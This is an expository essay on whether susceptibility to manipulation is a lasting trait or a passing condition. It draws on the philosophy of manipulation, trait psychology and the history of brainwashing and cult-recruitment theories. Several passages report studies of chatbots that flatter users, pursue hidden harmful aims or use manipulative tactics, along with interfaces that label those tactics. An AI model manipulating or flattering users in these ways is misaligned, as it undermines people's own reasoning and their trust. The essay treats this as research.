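# Is Susceptibility to Manipulation a Fixed Trait of a Few or a Condition Anyone Can Enter?

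## What it means to call susceptibility a trait or a condition

Susceptibility to manipulation is the probability that a given person, at a given time, yields to a given attempt at influence. Frauds, high-pressure sales, cult recruitment and, lately, chatbot flattery work on some people and fail on others. One common explanation is that those who yield are, and always have been, more trusting or suggestible than most. Another is that people yield because of their circumstances, such as a bereavement, several nights of poor sleep or a skilled approach at the wrong moment.

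Suppose a retired teacher sends her savings to a caller who claims to work for her bank's fraud department. Her son says she has always believed what people tell her. Her neighbour points out that her husband died in March, that she had barely slept that week, and that the caller kept her on the line for two hours and warned her not to hang up. The son attributes the loss to her character, while the neighbour attributes it to her circumstances and the caller's tactics. They can both be right, but the son will try to protect other trusting people, and the neighbour will try to protect anyone who has recently been bereaved.

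### What counts as manipulation

Philosophers paid little attention to everyday manipulation until recently, and they still disagree about what it is. Robert Noggle sorts most of the proposed accounts into three families in *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018, revised March 2026). Some philosophers hold that manipulation bypasses a person's reason, others that it is trickery, and others that it is pressure that stops short of force. Each idea fits some familiar tactics and misses others. The trickery account, for example, fits Iago, who tricks Othello into unfounded jealousy, but not a teenager who nags a parent for a new phone, because the parent knows exactly what is going on and may buy the phone anyway.

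An influential version of the first idea comes from Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*. They define manipulation as influencing people's decisions intentionally and covertly, by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. The influence is hidden if the target is unaware of it and could not easily become aware of it. They reason that people who know someone is trying to influence them can take that into account, so the decision remains theirs. Noggle objects that nagging, peer pressure and guilt trips are fairly obvious, yet most people call them manipulation. Susser and colleagues suspect that such cases are usually failed attempts to hide the strategy. That may be right about many guilt trips, but it is less convincing about nagging, which works even when done openly.

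Noggle's own solution, in *Manipulation* (2025), is that all manipulation works by getting the target to make a mistake. Trickery induces a false belief, a misplaced emotion or attention to the wrong thing. Pressure gets the target to act against their own better judgement, which philosophers call akrasia. The parent still thinks the phone is a bad idea but pays for it to get some peace. Noggle concedes in his encyclopedia entry that manipulative pressure may not always work this way.

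A working definition of manipulation that covers both the trick and the nagging is influence that bypasses a person's reasoning instead of giving it something to weigh. This is somewhat too broad, since gruesome photographs on cigarette packets and a good suit at a job interview both move people through their feelings, and neither seems manipulative. But the breadth is useful for questions about susceptibility. A definition that required concealment would exclude someone who knows that a chatbot flatters everybody and warms to it anyway, and that person's behaviour is part of what needs explaining.

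Terms close to manipulation are easier to define. Rational persuasion offers reasons that a person can examine and reject. Coercion leaves a person only one reasonable option, as when a robber threatens someone with a knife. In both cases the target usually knows what is happening. Deception plants a false belief, and Susser and colleagues class it as a special case of manipulation. The caller deceives the teacher when he says he works for the bank. He also manipulates her by other means when he keeps her on the line so that she has no chance to think or ring her son.

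Susceptibility concerns whether manipulation succeeds, not how often it is attempted. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, measured attempts and success separately in nine experiments at Google DeepMind, with 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India. How often the AI model used manipulative tactics did not consistently predict how far people changed their beliefs or behaviour. Akbulut and colleagues call their measure of success "persuasive efficacy" because a participant may have responded to a manipulative cue or to a good argument. Any study that counts changed minds has this problem, since being persuaded by a good argument does not make a person gullible.

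Some definitions of manipulation can nearly settle in advance whether susceptibility is a trait or a condition, depending on how we read them. Joel Rudinow, in a 1978 paper that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy places among the earliest analyses, defined manipulation as deception or playing on a supposed weakness of the target. If "weakness" meant a lasting flaw of character, then much successful manipulation would, by definition, involve a target with such a flaw. But the definition doesn't require that reading, because a weakness can also be temporary, lasting as little as two weeks.

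### Traits, states and situations

A stable trait is a characteristic that differs between people and lasts for years. One example is suggestibility, as in a man who has adopted other people's version of events in every job and friendship. A temporary state is a condition that a person enters and leaves, such as grogginess after a night without sleep. The situation is whatever surrounds the person, including the manipulator's technique, the setting, and who else is present. A customer listening to a salesman at the kitchen table is in a different situation when their sister is there than when she has gone home.

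One event can change more than one of these. When the teacher's husband died, she entered a state, grief, and she also lost the person who would have told her to put the phone down, which changed her situation. A researcher who finds that widows lose more money to fraud has therefore not shown that grief impairs judgement.

Psychologists have long argued about whether behaviour depends more on the person or the situation. *Investigating the association between social interactions and personality states dynamics* describes a person perspective, on which people act similarly over time and traits are worth measuring, and a situation perspective, on which behaviour depends mostly on circumstances and the same individual varies a great deal. The paper also notes that hardly anyone could deny that both matter. The evidence that *How Stable, Really?* reviews supports this. Traits are moderately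 consistent over long periods, and more so as people get older, while behaviour varies widely from one situation to the next. A trait is therefore something like an average, so a person who is trusting on the whole may still be stubborn on a particular occasion.

Outside the laboratory, a person's state is hard to separate neatly from their situation, because a manipulator who can detect a bad mood can time an approach to coincide with it. Susser and colleagues recount a 2017 report in an Australian newspaper about internal Facebook documents, which described an ability to work out when young users felt "stressed", "anxious" or "a failure". Facebook said that it had never used this ability to target advertisements at teenagers.

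With chatbots, the situation can also depend on the person. *The User-In-Context Framework* (Fabes, Martin and Costanzo, 2026) starts from the observation that different people respond differently to chatbots, as does the same person at different times. It separates what the user brings, such as personality, age and attachment style, from surrounding layers that range from the interface to the company's content policies and the wider culture. But a chatbot that remembers its user adapts to that user, so by the five-hundredth conversation the person is responding to a noticeably different chatbot from the one at the tenth, and has partly shaped it. The framework is intended to guide future research and reports no measurements of its own. If it is right, a user who likes agreement may help make the chatbot more agreeable over some months, and it becomes hard to separate the effects of the trait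 from those of the situation.

### Three meanings of "anyone"

The claim that manipulation can work on anyone sounds like a single claim and is at least three.

If calling susceptibility a condition means that everyone is equally susceptible, the evidence is against it, and few people would explicitly defend it. Susser and colleagues note that the familiar biases in human judgement affect everyone, but to different degrees, and they cite research in which personality, cultural background and mood altered the effect.

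The claim that anyone can become susceptible might mean that everyone has a breaking point, some combination of technique and pressure that would succeed on them. People could still differ enormously, since a compliment might be enough for one person while another gives way only after six months of isolation. The claim is also very hard to test, because whenever an attempt fails, a defender can reply that a stronger one would have worked. And the surest ways of breaking someone, such as hunger, confinement and threats, are forms of coercion, so giving way under them shows little about a person's susceptibility to manipulation.

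The claim that anyone can become susceptible might also mean that everyone goes through periods of raised risk. Researchers could, in principle, test this by following people through a bereavement or a move to a new city and checking whether they yield to manipulation more often than before. "Raised" here means higher than a person's own usual level, so a very resistant person in the worst month of her life may still be at lower risk than a pliable person in a good month. The warning "It could happen to you" is fair if it means that the listener's own risk will rise at some point, but it misleads a listener who takes it to mean that everyone is equally at risk.

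### How both answers can be true

Odds can help show how traits and circumstances combine. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not, so a 20% chance is odds of 0.25 (20 divided by 80). An odds ratio is the odds of an outcome in one group divided by the odds in another, so 1 means no difference and 4 means the odds are four times as high in the first group. Researchers often prefer odds to percentages because odds can always be multiplied, whereas four times a 60% chance would exceed 100%. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds converts them back to a chance.

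Now take three invented people and an invented situation, say a well-rehearsed caller late at night, that multiplies everyone's odds of yielding by 4.

| Invented person | Usual chance | Usual odds | Odds in the situation | Chance in the situation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resistant | 2% | 0.02 | 0.08 | about 7.5% |
| Middling | 20% | 0.25 | 1 | 50% |
| Pliable | 60% | 1.5 | 6 | about 86% |

All three have moved, and the middling person has gone from probably safe to an even chance of being manipulated, but their ranking hasn't changed. A psychologist who tested these people on an ordinary day and again during the late-night call would find the same ranking both times, and could reasonably report a stable trait. A colleague who compared the two occasions could just as reasonably report a powerful situation, without contradicting the psychologist's finding.

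The ranking holds because the situation affects all three people at once, which seldom happens in life. If only the middling person goes through a difficult stretch that multiplies the odds of yielding by 8, that person's chance rises to about 67%, above the pliable person's usual 60%. So a trait can be real and still be a poor guide to who will yield in a given week.

The single multiplier is also an assumption. If people are not equally open to every bias, someone who resists flattery may give in when frightened, and people may be pliable only to particular approaches rather than in general. Much of the trait view depends on how far susceptibility to one technique goes along with susceptibility to another, which is an empirical question.

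Differences between people also matter less at the extremes. The *Proposal of a Nonlinear Interaction of Person and Situation (NIPS) model* discusses earlier work by Marshall and Brown on aggression, in which personality has almost no effect when provocation is very low, because hardly anyone lashes out, or very high, because a great many people do. Similarly, an exam question that everybody gets right doesn't help an examiner identify the clever students. The same arithmetic applies to gullibility. If a technique multiplied the odds of yielding by 100, the three invented people would have about a 67%, 96% and 99% chance of yielding. Their order would stay the same, but the gap between the middling and the pliable person would shrink from 40 points to 3. A study in which nearly everyone or nearly no one yields will therefore tend to find that personality hardly matters, whatever its effect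 in between.

Susceptibility could be both a trait and a condition, so evidence for one is not necessarily evidence against the other. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 488 people to seek advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden aim, with or without an interface that labelled its manipulative tactics as they appeared. Those who saw the labels shifted their beliefs towards the chatbot's aim 78% less. Random assignment spreads trusting and sceptical people across both groups, so the labels must account for the difference, which is strong evidence that situations matter. The result does not show whether the most suggestible people in each group still shifted the most.

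The people most susceptible to manipulation may be a minority of its victims. If people of average susceptibility outnumber highly susceptible people ten to one, they will make up most of the victims even if each is only a third as likely to be manipulated. So a fraud investigator who meets mostly ordinary victims can't conclude that everyone is equally easy to fool.

People have argued about this question longest in relation to cults, which sociologists of religion mostly call new religious movements, because joining one can change a person's beliefs, friends and loyalties together, and relatives badly want to know whether the convert chose it. If brainwashing is real, meaning that an organised programme of influence can change beliefs and loyalty against a person's prior inclinations, the convert is a victim; otherwise, the convert is an adult who made an unpopular choice. Parents, former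 members, scholars and the groups themselves therefore had strong reasons to keep disagreeing.

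## The case that strong techniques can capture almost anyone

The word "brainwashing" reached American readers in September 1950, in an article by the journalist Edward Hunter for the *Miami News*. Hunter, who had worked in wartime intelligence and later with the CIA, took the word from a Chinese phrase, *xǐ nǎo*, "wash the brain". According to Pick's *The history of brainwashing*, he warned that enemy states were perfecting a new mixture of ideology, medicine and psychology, but he was vague about how it worked and at one point compared it to witchcraft. He was clearer about the result, and *Conversion and "Brainwashing" in New Religious Movements* (Anthony and Robbins, 2004) quotes his prediction that the victim would become a "living puppet". Hunter also thought the process depended on the victim's ignorance of it, so people who understood it might hold out.

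The Korean War had begun that summer, and soon some American prisoners were signing confessions and praising their captors. The methods were less exotic than Hunter's account suggested. Edgar Schein, a psychologist, interviewed returning prisoners in 1953, and Global Dashboard's *Coercive persuasion* (2007) summarises what he learned. The Chinese would get a man to admit that America had some faults, then to write out a list of them and sign it, then to read the list to a discussion group or over the radio. By Schein's account, only a few men avoided collaborating altogether, and most of the others collaborated through acts that seemed trivial to them at the time.

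So nearly everyone yielded somewhat, but few changed their minds. Of the several thousand American prisoners who survived, 21 refused to go home. Anthony and Robbins, critics of the brainwashing idea, cite a 1956 review by the physicians Lawrence Hinkle and Harold Wolff, which concluded that the prisoners who really embraced Communist ideas had been somewhat sympathetic to them beforehand. But *Communist Interrogation and Indoctrination*, by Wolff and Hinkle, describes prisoners of intelligence and strong character who had every reason to oppose their captors and still signed plainly false confessions. Strong pressure can make almost anyone say something, and the theorists who came after Hunter had to explain how it might also make people believe it.

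### Lifton's prisoners and his eight criteria

The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton went to Hong Kong in 1954 and interviewed 25 Westerners who had come out of Chinese prisons and 15 Chinese who had been through "thought reform", the official programme for remaking people's political outlook. In *Thought Reform and the Psychology of Totalism* (1961), he considered the programme one of the most powerful attempts at human manipulation ever made, though he rejected the popular picture of an irresistible method of mind control.

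One of Lifton's subjects, a French doctor whom he calls Vincent, spent the early weeks of his imprisonment in chains while interrogators told him that he was not really a doctor and that his practice was a cover for spying. His cellmates joined in. After two months the treatment suddenly became friendly, and he could learn what sort of confession would satisfy his captors. Another prisoner, a priest, remembered a judge who gave him tea and cigarettes on Christmas Day and sympathised with him over his treatment before asking for a really good confession. In Lifton's account, the kindness mattered as much as the cruelty because it came when the prisoner was close to collapse and showed him a way out.

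All 25 Westerners eventually made an incriminating confession, but only a few seemed to be converts when they came out. Fifteen were openly confused about what they believed, and nearly all drifted back towards something like their earlier selves. Lifton also found that the programme affected some people more than others. Personality type mattered less than how well a person was "put together" and how easily guilt and shame could undermine him. This is a claim about stable traits, even though later writers cited Lifton's work more than any other to show the power of the situation.

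His most influential chapter describes the surroundings and not the prisoners. He calls an environment totalist to the extent that it shows eight features.

| Lifton's criterion | What happens in the group |
|---|---|
| Milieu control | The group controls what members see, hear, read and say, and in the end what they tell themselves |
| Mystical manipulation | Leaders stage experiences that seem to arise spontaneously and to serve a higher purpose |
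| Demand for purity | Everything is either pure or impure, and members must strive for a perfection nobody reaches |
| Cult of confession | Members confess constantly, sometimes to things they never did, and the group owns what they reveal |
| Sacred science | The doctrine is beyond question and also claims to be scientifically exact |
| Loading the language | Stock phrases close off a subject before anyone can think about it |
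| Doctrine over person | When a member's experience contradicts the doctrine, the member must reinterpret the experience |
| Dispensing of existence | The group decides who counts as a real person and who does not |

Lifton meant the eight criteria as a way to answer people who asked whether a particular institution wasn't "just like brainwashing". He wrote that no setting meets them all completely and that many fairly moderate ones show some signs. In a 1989 preface he recalled that deprogrammers, who tried to talk recruits out of cults, had taken up the chapter, and that cult leaders were studying it too, apparently to show that their own groups were different. A group's score on the criteria measures how hard it presses its members, but not how many of them yield.

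### Schein's three stages

Schein found the attitude research of his day too superficial to explain what had happened to the prisoners. In *Kurt Lewins Change Theory* (2014), he recalls turning instead to the psychologist Kurt Lewin, who had divided change into unfreezing, changing and refreezing.

Unfreezing destroys a person's confidence in who he is and what he knows. Captors and cellmates attack his past, prove to him that he controls nothing, and exploit the guilt he already feels. Changing begins when they offer relief, easing the pressure as he learns to describe his life in their terms. Prisoners who are further along show him how. In refreezing, the group rewards the new behaviour and keeps away anyone who might question it. A belief that depends on the group ought to weaken when the person leaves it, and it did in most of the released prisoners.

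Other prisoners were essential to the method. Schein (1960), in *Brainwashing*, doubted popular writers' claim that the Chinese owed much to Pavlov's experiments with conditioned dogs. Soviet interrogators usually isolated a prisoner, whereas the Chinese put him in a small group of prisoners at least as far along in their reform as he was. Each wrote a detailed autobiography, and the others competed to find reactionary tendencies in it. Under that much scrutiny, it was hard to keep up a pretence for long. Schein, Schneier and Barker (1961), in *Coercive Persuasion*, concluded that the prisoners had been "coerced into allowing themselves to be persuaded".

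### Doing without the prison

If force mainly kept people in the room, then something else that kept them there might work just as well. By this reasoning, people in the 1970s extended the idea from Chinese prisons to religious groups in California.

Lifton had supplied some evidence for it. Most thought reform took place outside prisons, in schools, offices and special "revolutionary universities" that many students sought to enter. He judged that it worked much better on Chinese citizens than on imprisoned Westerners. Later research on prisoners of war also found that beliefs changed more when captors used little or no violence. But Lifton's comparison cannot show that the technique made the difference, because many young Chinese already admired the revolution and all of them had to make a career under the new government. Schein himself noted that the idealism of the message strongly affected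 serious young people.

Louis Jolyon West, a psychiatrist who had worked on the prisoner-of-war cases, said in 1975 that cults produced a "pseudo-conversion" through unthinking group activity, lack of sleep and conditioning. The psychiatrist John Clark distinguished a convert's original personality, which had developed slowly, from the one the cult had suddenly imposed. Margaret Singer, a clinical psychologist who had studied returned prisoners with Schein, and the sociologist Richard Ofshe argued in 1986 that the newer programmes were stronger than the Chinese ones. In their view, the Chinese had mostly attacked a person's political and social views, while the newer groups borrowed methods from psychotherapy and attacked the person's emotional stability and sense of self.

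Singer gave the fullest account of how this could work without physical confinement. In *Cults in Our Midst* (1995), written with Janja Lalich, a former member of a radical political group, she listed six conditions. A hypothetical example shows how they fit together. A student who has just moved to a city accepts a dinner invitation from friendly people who say they run a volunteer project.

1. She does not know that anyone means to change her, and the changes come one small step at a time. The dinner leads to a weekend in the country, and the weekend to a week.
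2. The group controls her surroundings and especially her time. Lectures, singing and chores fill the day, and she is never alone with another newcomer.
3. The group makes her feel powerless. She is far from her friends, her job and everything she is good at, and her old judgement seems to be no use here.
4. Rewards and punishments discourage whatever belongs to her former self. When she makes her usual jokes, nobody laughs.
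5. Rewards and punishments also teach her the group's beliefs and manners. When she uses one of its phrases, people beam at her.
6. The system is closed. If she objects to something, the fault lies in her, and only the leader may alter the doctrine.

Deception comes first because it removes the resistance that a captive starts with. A prisoner of war knows who his enemies are, but the student believes she is among friends. She decides only whether to stay for the weekend, not whether to join a cult. Gradual commitment then gives her a reason to continue. Since nobody forced her to come, she is likely to explain her behaviour by supposing that she believes in what the group is doing, whereas a prisoner can explain his by the force used against him. By the time she learns what the group is, she may have left her course, given away her savings and quarrelled with her parents. Singer thought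 the resulting bond could be far stronger than any a captor creates by force.

The argument explains well why a sensible person might go to the farmhouse. It explains less well why she would stay after learning the truth, since a student who can walk to the bus stop is very different from a prisoner. Singer's later conditions have to explain that, especially the control of conversation. Ofshe and others cited a large psychotherapy community whose leaders had assaulted, humiliated and exploited their clients. At a meeting of several hundred members, people were able to voice their private doubts. When they discovered how many others shared them, they rebelled and the organisation collapsed. The case shows how well enforced silence can hold a group together. It also suggests that many members had kept their own judgement and thought they were alone in their doubts, rather than acquired a new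 self.

Singer argued for these views in American courts and chaired a task force on the subject for the American Psychological Association. The association rejected the task force's report, but Amitrani and Di Marzio (2000) show in *"Mind Control" in New Religious Movements and the American Psychological Association* that it also said it lacked the information to take a position.

### Ordinary recruits, and who the clinicians met

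These writers agreed that cults did not depend on recruiting the mentally ill. Singer and Lalich wrote that about two-thirds of recruits came from normal families and had been behaving as expected for their age. Michael Langone, a psychologist who edited a journal on cults, also described most recruits as fairly normal people, many of them under unusual stress when the group found them. Clark wrote in 1979 of a "nearly universal susceptibility to sudden change", though he judged only about 40% of the more than 60 people he had studied to have been essentially normal, and about 60% to have been disturbed and unhappy for years. Singer estimated at the time that 75% were normal. Two experienced clinicians who differ that much were probably seeing different kinds of people, using different standards, or both.

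The boldest claim came from Philip Zimbardo, the psychologist who ran the Stanford prison experiment. In a 1997 article for the American Psychological Association's newspaper, he argued that cults use everyday tactics of influence at greater intensity, not exotic methods, and that under the right conditions you or I could come to do whatever any cult member has done. He drew chiefly on social psychology experiments that had led ordinary volunteers to do surprising things. But a textbook he co-wrote in 1977 notes, in a passage that Anthony and Robbins quote, that when many influences work over a long period on some people and not on others, observers tend to attribute the difference to those people's traits and give less credit to the technique. The claim that anyone can be captured therefore has to be judged against how many people walked away.

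A more extreme case is Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese group whose members released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995. Kent (2008), in *Contemporary Uses of the Brainwashing Concept*, cites a journalist who followed the trials and said that the members "could have been anybody". The journalist also reported that the group gave recruits a drink containing LSD without telling them, then isolated them for up to ten hours with the leader's photograph and recorded sermons. The recruits took their hallucinations for a miracle. Secretly drugging people might well work on almost anyone, so this case reveals little about groups that rely on dinners and lectures.

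The clinicians' evidence has a more general weakness, because people do not come to clinicians at random. By January 1979 Singer had interviewed nearly 300 current and former cult members, but the people who see a clinician tend to be patients, worried families, and former members who are angry or hurt. Contented members mostly stay away, as do people who left after a year without much trouble. Such a sample also leaves out people who went to one dinner and never returned, so it cannot show what share of those approached gave in.

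The finding that recruits were "normal" also doesn't show that they were no more susceptible than other people. Clark relied on examinations and on histories from relatives, who were describing what a son or daughter had been like before something terrible happened. Even if those histories were accurate, a person can have no mental disorder and still be more trusting or suggestible than most, which screening for illness will not detect.

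What former members learn after the events may also shape how they remember them. Kent retells the story of Michael Winstead, who belonged to the political movement around Lyndon LaRouche. After hearing a lecture on brainwashing, Winstead found a 1957 book on the subject in a library, felt ill as he recognised his own last six months in it, and left the movement within days. He may have understood for the first time what people were doing to him, or the book may have given him a way of describing an experience he would otherwise have put differently. Dick Anthony, a psychologist and the leading critic of brainwashing theories, argued that former members often learn from the anti-cult movement to describe themselves as brainwashed, and that this spares them blame for having joined. Their accounts may still be true, and only former members can describe certain practices from the inside. But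 these accounts are much better evidence of what a group did than of how many people it would have worked on.

### Zablocki's narrower theory

The sociologist Benjamin Zablocki tried to save the idea of brainwashing by giving up the part that was hardest to defend, an explanation of how cults find members. Zablocki (2005) reprints a theory he had published four years earlier, together with a long reply to Anthony. He assumes that a group with an attractive leader is easy to enter and that any large, mobile society contains plenty of people looking for one. In his sense, brainwashing is what certain groups then do to certain members to produce what he calls a deployable agent, a member who keeps obeying when it requires real personal sacrifice and nobody is watching.

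In the first of three phases, the group strips away the member's old convictions and attachments, which leaves her hungry for new ones. In the second, she imitates the others and relies on them for beliefs and comfort, but doesn't yet feel unable to live without them. In the third, she goes through a symbolic death and rebirth and takes pride in the new convictions as her own. Throughout, the group alternates harshness with kindness, and she confesses repeatedly, much as Vincent did. As a result, she should come to accept whatever the leader currently teaches, even if it contradicts last month's teaching (Zablocki calls this hyper-credulity), and to depend on belonging for her self-respect (relational enmeshment).

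Together these raise her exit costs, meaning how much she believes she would lose by leaving. Zablocki suggests thinking of them as the bribe it would take to get someone to leave: a person who would go for $1,000 has lower exit costs than one who would refuse anything under $1,000,000. In cults, exit costs are mostly emotional and spiritual. A member may be legally free to leave at any time and still panic at the idea, because everyone she loves is inside and she has come to believe that life outside is worthless. When she can't imagine leaving, it makes sense for her to do almost anything the group asks.

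Zablocki also explains that a group would attempt the process to reduce the need for supervision, which takes a lot of resources, especially when members work far away. The process is worthwhile only if it saves more resources in supervision than it uses. Groups that send members out alone to raise money should therefore be more likely to attempt it than groups whose members all live and work in one place.

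The theory describes a mechanism that other researchers can use to study differences between people. Zablocki compares it to Solomon Asch's experiments on conformity, in which people gave an obviously wrong answer about the length of a line because everyone else in the room had done so. Asch's finding doesn't specify who will conform, but later researchers used it to find out what sort of person holds out. Similarly, Zablocki presumes that most cult members joined and stayed because of motives or traits they already had. He leaves open whether such traits also predict who becomes a deployable agent, and either answer would be consistent with the theory. His position is therefore very different from Zimbardo's "you or I", since someone who thinks that susceptibility is largely a trait could accept all of Zablocki's theory.

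Anthony's main charge was that all brainwashing theories, including Zablocki's, make the untestable claim that cults destroy their members' free will. Zablocki divides Anthony's critique into 98 propositions and finds that 32 of them depend on this charge. He answers that he never made the claim. He doesn't consider free will a scientific concept, and when he calls a member less "free" to leave, he means it as an economist would, that the member must give up more to leave. He does compare attachment to the group to an addiction, but addicts can and do stop, with great effort. He grants that Anthony's criticism was fair to various clinicians, and names Singer as the most notorious of them.

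This is a convincing defence of the theory Zablocki reprints. But Anthony had some excuse for his reading, because in 1997 Zablocki had written of influences "so overwhelming that they actually restructure one's core beliefs". Zablocki replies that this was part of his conjectures about why brainwashing works, not part of the theory that it exists. He also concludes that none of the 98 propositions is a valid criticism, but he was judging criticism of his own work.

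A harder problem is that high exit costs are common. A nun of thirty years, an army officer and a contented husband would all need a very large bribe to leave, even if nobody had brainwashed them. So to identify brainwashing, a researcher would also have to show that a particular process had raised those costs.

### What could be checked

Zablocki proposes to measure exit costs with a questionnaire, as psychologists measure self-esteem, before and after a member goes through the process. The costs should rise, and by more than they do among members who did not go through it. He argues that a high rate of departures would not settle the matter, because a group can lose most of its members and still have a core who cannot bring themselves to leave. The theory would be wrong if members obeyed only while the pressure continued. The group should also be able to supervise them less afterwards,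 saving more resources than the process used.

The broader claim that strong techniques can capture almost anyone makes stronger predictions. Most people who go through the full programme should join, and those who join should differ little in personality from those who refuse. Testing this requires counting everyone who attended, including those who left within the hour.

Singer's account attributes recruits' lack of resistance to ignorance, so it also predicts that those who learn at the first dinner who their hosts are and what members give up will join far less often than those who are not told. If both groups joined equally often, deception could not have the effect she claims.

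## The case that recruits are seekers who choose

Most sociologists who studied the new religions thought the clinicians were describing only the recruiter's part in an encounter. When a member invites a stranger to dinner, the stranger usually has reasons for accepting. The best-known of these critics include Eileen Barker, a British sociologist who studied people attending workshops of Sun Myung Moon's Unification Church. Others are the American sociologists David Bromley, James Richardson and Thomas Robbins; Dick Anthony, who often wrote with Robbins; and Massimo Introvigne of CESNUR, a centre for the study of new religions.

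Few of those who deny that cults brainwash people believe that only odd or gullible people join, though their denial may seem to imply it. They describe recruits as people who want something, such as a purpose, friends or a closer relation to God, and who judge that the group might provide it. That judgement may be poor, as it may be when people marry or emigrate. The belief that recruits are a gullible fringe is popular, and John Clark, who thought that most recruits had been disturbed for years, came closer to it than Barker or Richardson did.

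If the critics are right, some of what looks like susceptibility is preference. A woman who has read about meditation for two years and then joins a group that meditates all day has hardly been manipulated. But people can also be manipulated while acting on their own motives, as when a man who wants to help the poor joins a group that falsely claims to feed them.

### The extrinsic model

Anthony and Robbins call the theory they oppose the "extrinsic model", because it places nearly all the causes of conversion outside the convert. In this model the recruit loses his free will completely, and his earlier wishes and beliefs count for little. Hypnosis or trance makes him suggestible, conditioning overwhelms his will, and his thinking deteriorates. The group then implants false ideas in him and covers his real self with a false one.

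Their main objection is that defenders of the model either deny the recruit's earlier wishes or mention them and then treat them as trivial. They also reject the model's claim about hypnosis. Clark had described a trance that the group maintains over several nights until the trance sustains itself. Anthony replies that researchers broadly agree that hypnosis cannot make people act against their own interests, and that Clark's claim can't be checked because nobody has a sure way to tell whether a person is hypnotised.

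Theorists need not accept the whole list. Zablocki disowned much of it, and Singer's six conditions do not require a trance. But the critics did not invent the strong version. In *Brainwashing and the Cults*, Melton contrasts Singer's articles, which could be read as describing unusually heavy social influence, with her evidence in court. In a 1983 declaration, which the American Psychological Association (1987) later quoted, Singer said that a recruit "in fact, loses the capacity to exercise his own free will and judgment".

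Anthony and Robbins also think the quarrel is fundamentally religious. A preacher and a deprogrammer may agree that a convert has acquired a new self and disagree only about which self is the true one. Anthony and Robbins argue that opponents of cults treat cool calculation as the mark of a free choice, so visions, surrender and strong emotion look like symptoms. This is a problem for anyone who defines manipulation as influence that bypasses reasoning, because much ordinary worship bypasses it too. It is less of a problem when recruiters lie about who they are, since most religions also condemn lying.

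### People who go looking

In 1985 Richardson contrasted two pictures of the convert. In one, the convert is passive and the group acts on him. In the other, which Richardson preferred, the convert wants to change, looks around, tries a group for a while and often moves on to another. Richardson had earlier called this a "conversion career". The psychiatrist Marc Galanter found that 90% of the Unification Church members he studied had previously been involved in another new religious movement. We would expect this if they were seekers, but also if they were easy to recruit and kept meeting recruiters, and we can't tell which from a count of past groups.

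Better evidence comes from surveys of people who had not joined anything. Anthony and Robbins summarise one by the sociologist Robert Wuthnow, who asked a random sample of people in the San Francisco Bay Area in the early 1970s about Yoga, Zen, Hare Krishna and similar groups. He measured how much they knew about unfamiliar religions, how liberal they were on matters such as sex and abortion, how free they were to experiment (young, single, mobile, without a settled career), and how dissatisfied they were with their lives. Of those who scored high on the first three, seven in eight were attracted to such groups and half had taken part in one. Among those with very low scores, as few as 5% were attracted. Dissatisfaction added little by itself and mattered only among people who already found unconventional religion acceptable.

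This counts against the idea that a group can pick up anyone who is miserable enough. It is weaker evidence about high-pressure groups, since a yoga class requires little commitment. Some people may also have acquired their liberal views from the groups. Wuthnow's results don't fit the trait view neatly either. Curiosity about religion may last a lifetime, but being young, single and mobile is a circumstance most people are in at some time.

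Some of the critics' best evidence comes from Zimbardo, who later made the "you or I" claim. In 1980 he and a colleague, Hartley, gave questionnaires to 1,000 high-school students in the same area, and 54% reported some contact with a cult or a recruiter. Of the students no recruiter had approached, 60% were open to attending a cult function, compared with 45% of those who had met a recruiter. The students who had met a recruiter and were still willing to go were not especially shy, ignorant or gullible. Zimbardo and Hartley concluded that a recruiter's target "may be a seeker of engagement".

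Anthony and Robbins ask how cults' techniques can be so powerful if meeting a cult puts people off. The question is fair for brief encounters, but a student who once talked to a recruiter on the street has not been through anything like Singer's programme. Zimbardo and Hartley also found that students with a kinder view of cult members were more likely to have had contact with a cult. They asked the students only once, so they could not tell whether the kinder view came before the contact.

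Barker compared people who joined the Unification Church with people who attended its workshops but didn't join, and with a matched group of outsiders. The joiners tended to come from conventional, respectable homes and to have had more exposure to organised religion. They were more likely than the outsiders to say they had already been trying to improve the world. Barker thought their upbringing had prepared them for religious answers. She also found deception and manipulation in the workshops, but because so few guests joined and stayed, she concluded that most recruits had made up their own minds.

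### The quarrel over Lifton and Schein

Singer and her colleagues told courts that their theory rested on Lifton and Schein. Anthony and Robbins reply that both men found something quite different. Schein thought the Chinese programme for prisoners of war was a relative failure, given the resources that went into it. He described the prisoners as alert and rational throughout, and he rejected the word "brainwashing". According to Anthony and Robbins, he also made physical imprisonment part of his definition of coercive persuasion.

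Lifton wrote that ideological totalism requires both immoderate ideas and people with equally immoderate character traits. The two Western prisoners who came closest to real conversion had such traits. One, whom he calls Miss Darrow, was a missionary's daughter who felt so guilty about her parents that she could not open letters from home. The other, Father Simon, was a Jesuit who had thrown himself into Catholicism, American know-how, Chinese life and Chinese communism in turn. Lifton saw in both a readiness to feel guilt, a confused sense of identity and a long habit of all-or-nothing commitment.

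Anthony and Robbins also rely on Hinkle and Wolff's review of the prisoners of war. If even captivity converted mainly people who already had some sympathy with their captors' ideas, a weekend of lectures is unlikely to convert people who have none. But other prisoners may have had the same mild sympathy and stayed unconverted, in which case sympathy alone cannot explain why a few converted. Another weakness is that Lifton knew the outcome of his two cases when he looked for early signs of it, and knowing that a priest changed sides makes it easy to find enthusiasm in his past.

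### A particular kind of identity

Anthony and Robbins base their own theory of who joins groups that are totalist in Lifton's sense on the work of Lifton's teacher, the psychoanalyst Erik Erikson. Erikson thought that some young people cannot reconcile adult responsibilities with their childhood sense of themselves. They swing between an impossibly good self-image and a very bad one. They may settle for the bad one, which Erikson called a negative identity, and live up to it through drugs or petty crime.

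A totalist group offers him a way out. He can take the good image as his own by identifying with the group's leader and its truth, and he can attribute the bad one to outsiders, whom the doctrine already describes as wicked. Anthony and Robbins call the result a "contrast identity" because the member defines himself largely by what he rejects. It takes both the person and the group to produce this identity, since the group attracts people with this problem and then makes it worse by rewarding them for seeing everything as good or evil.

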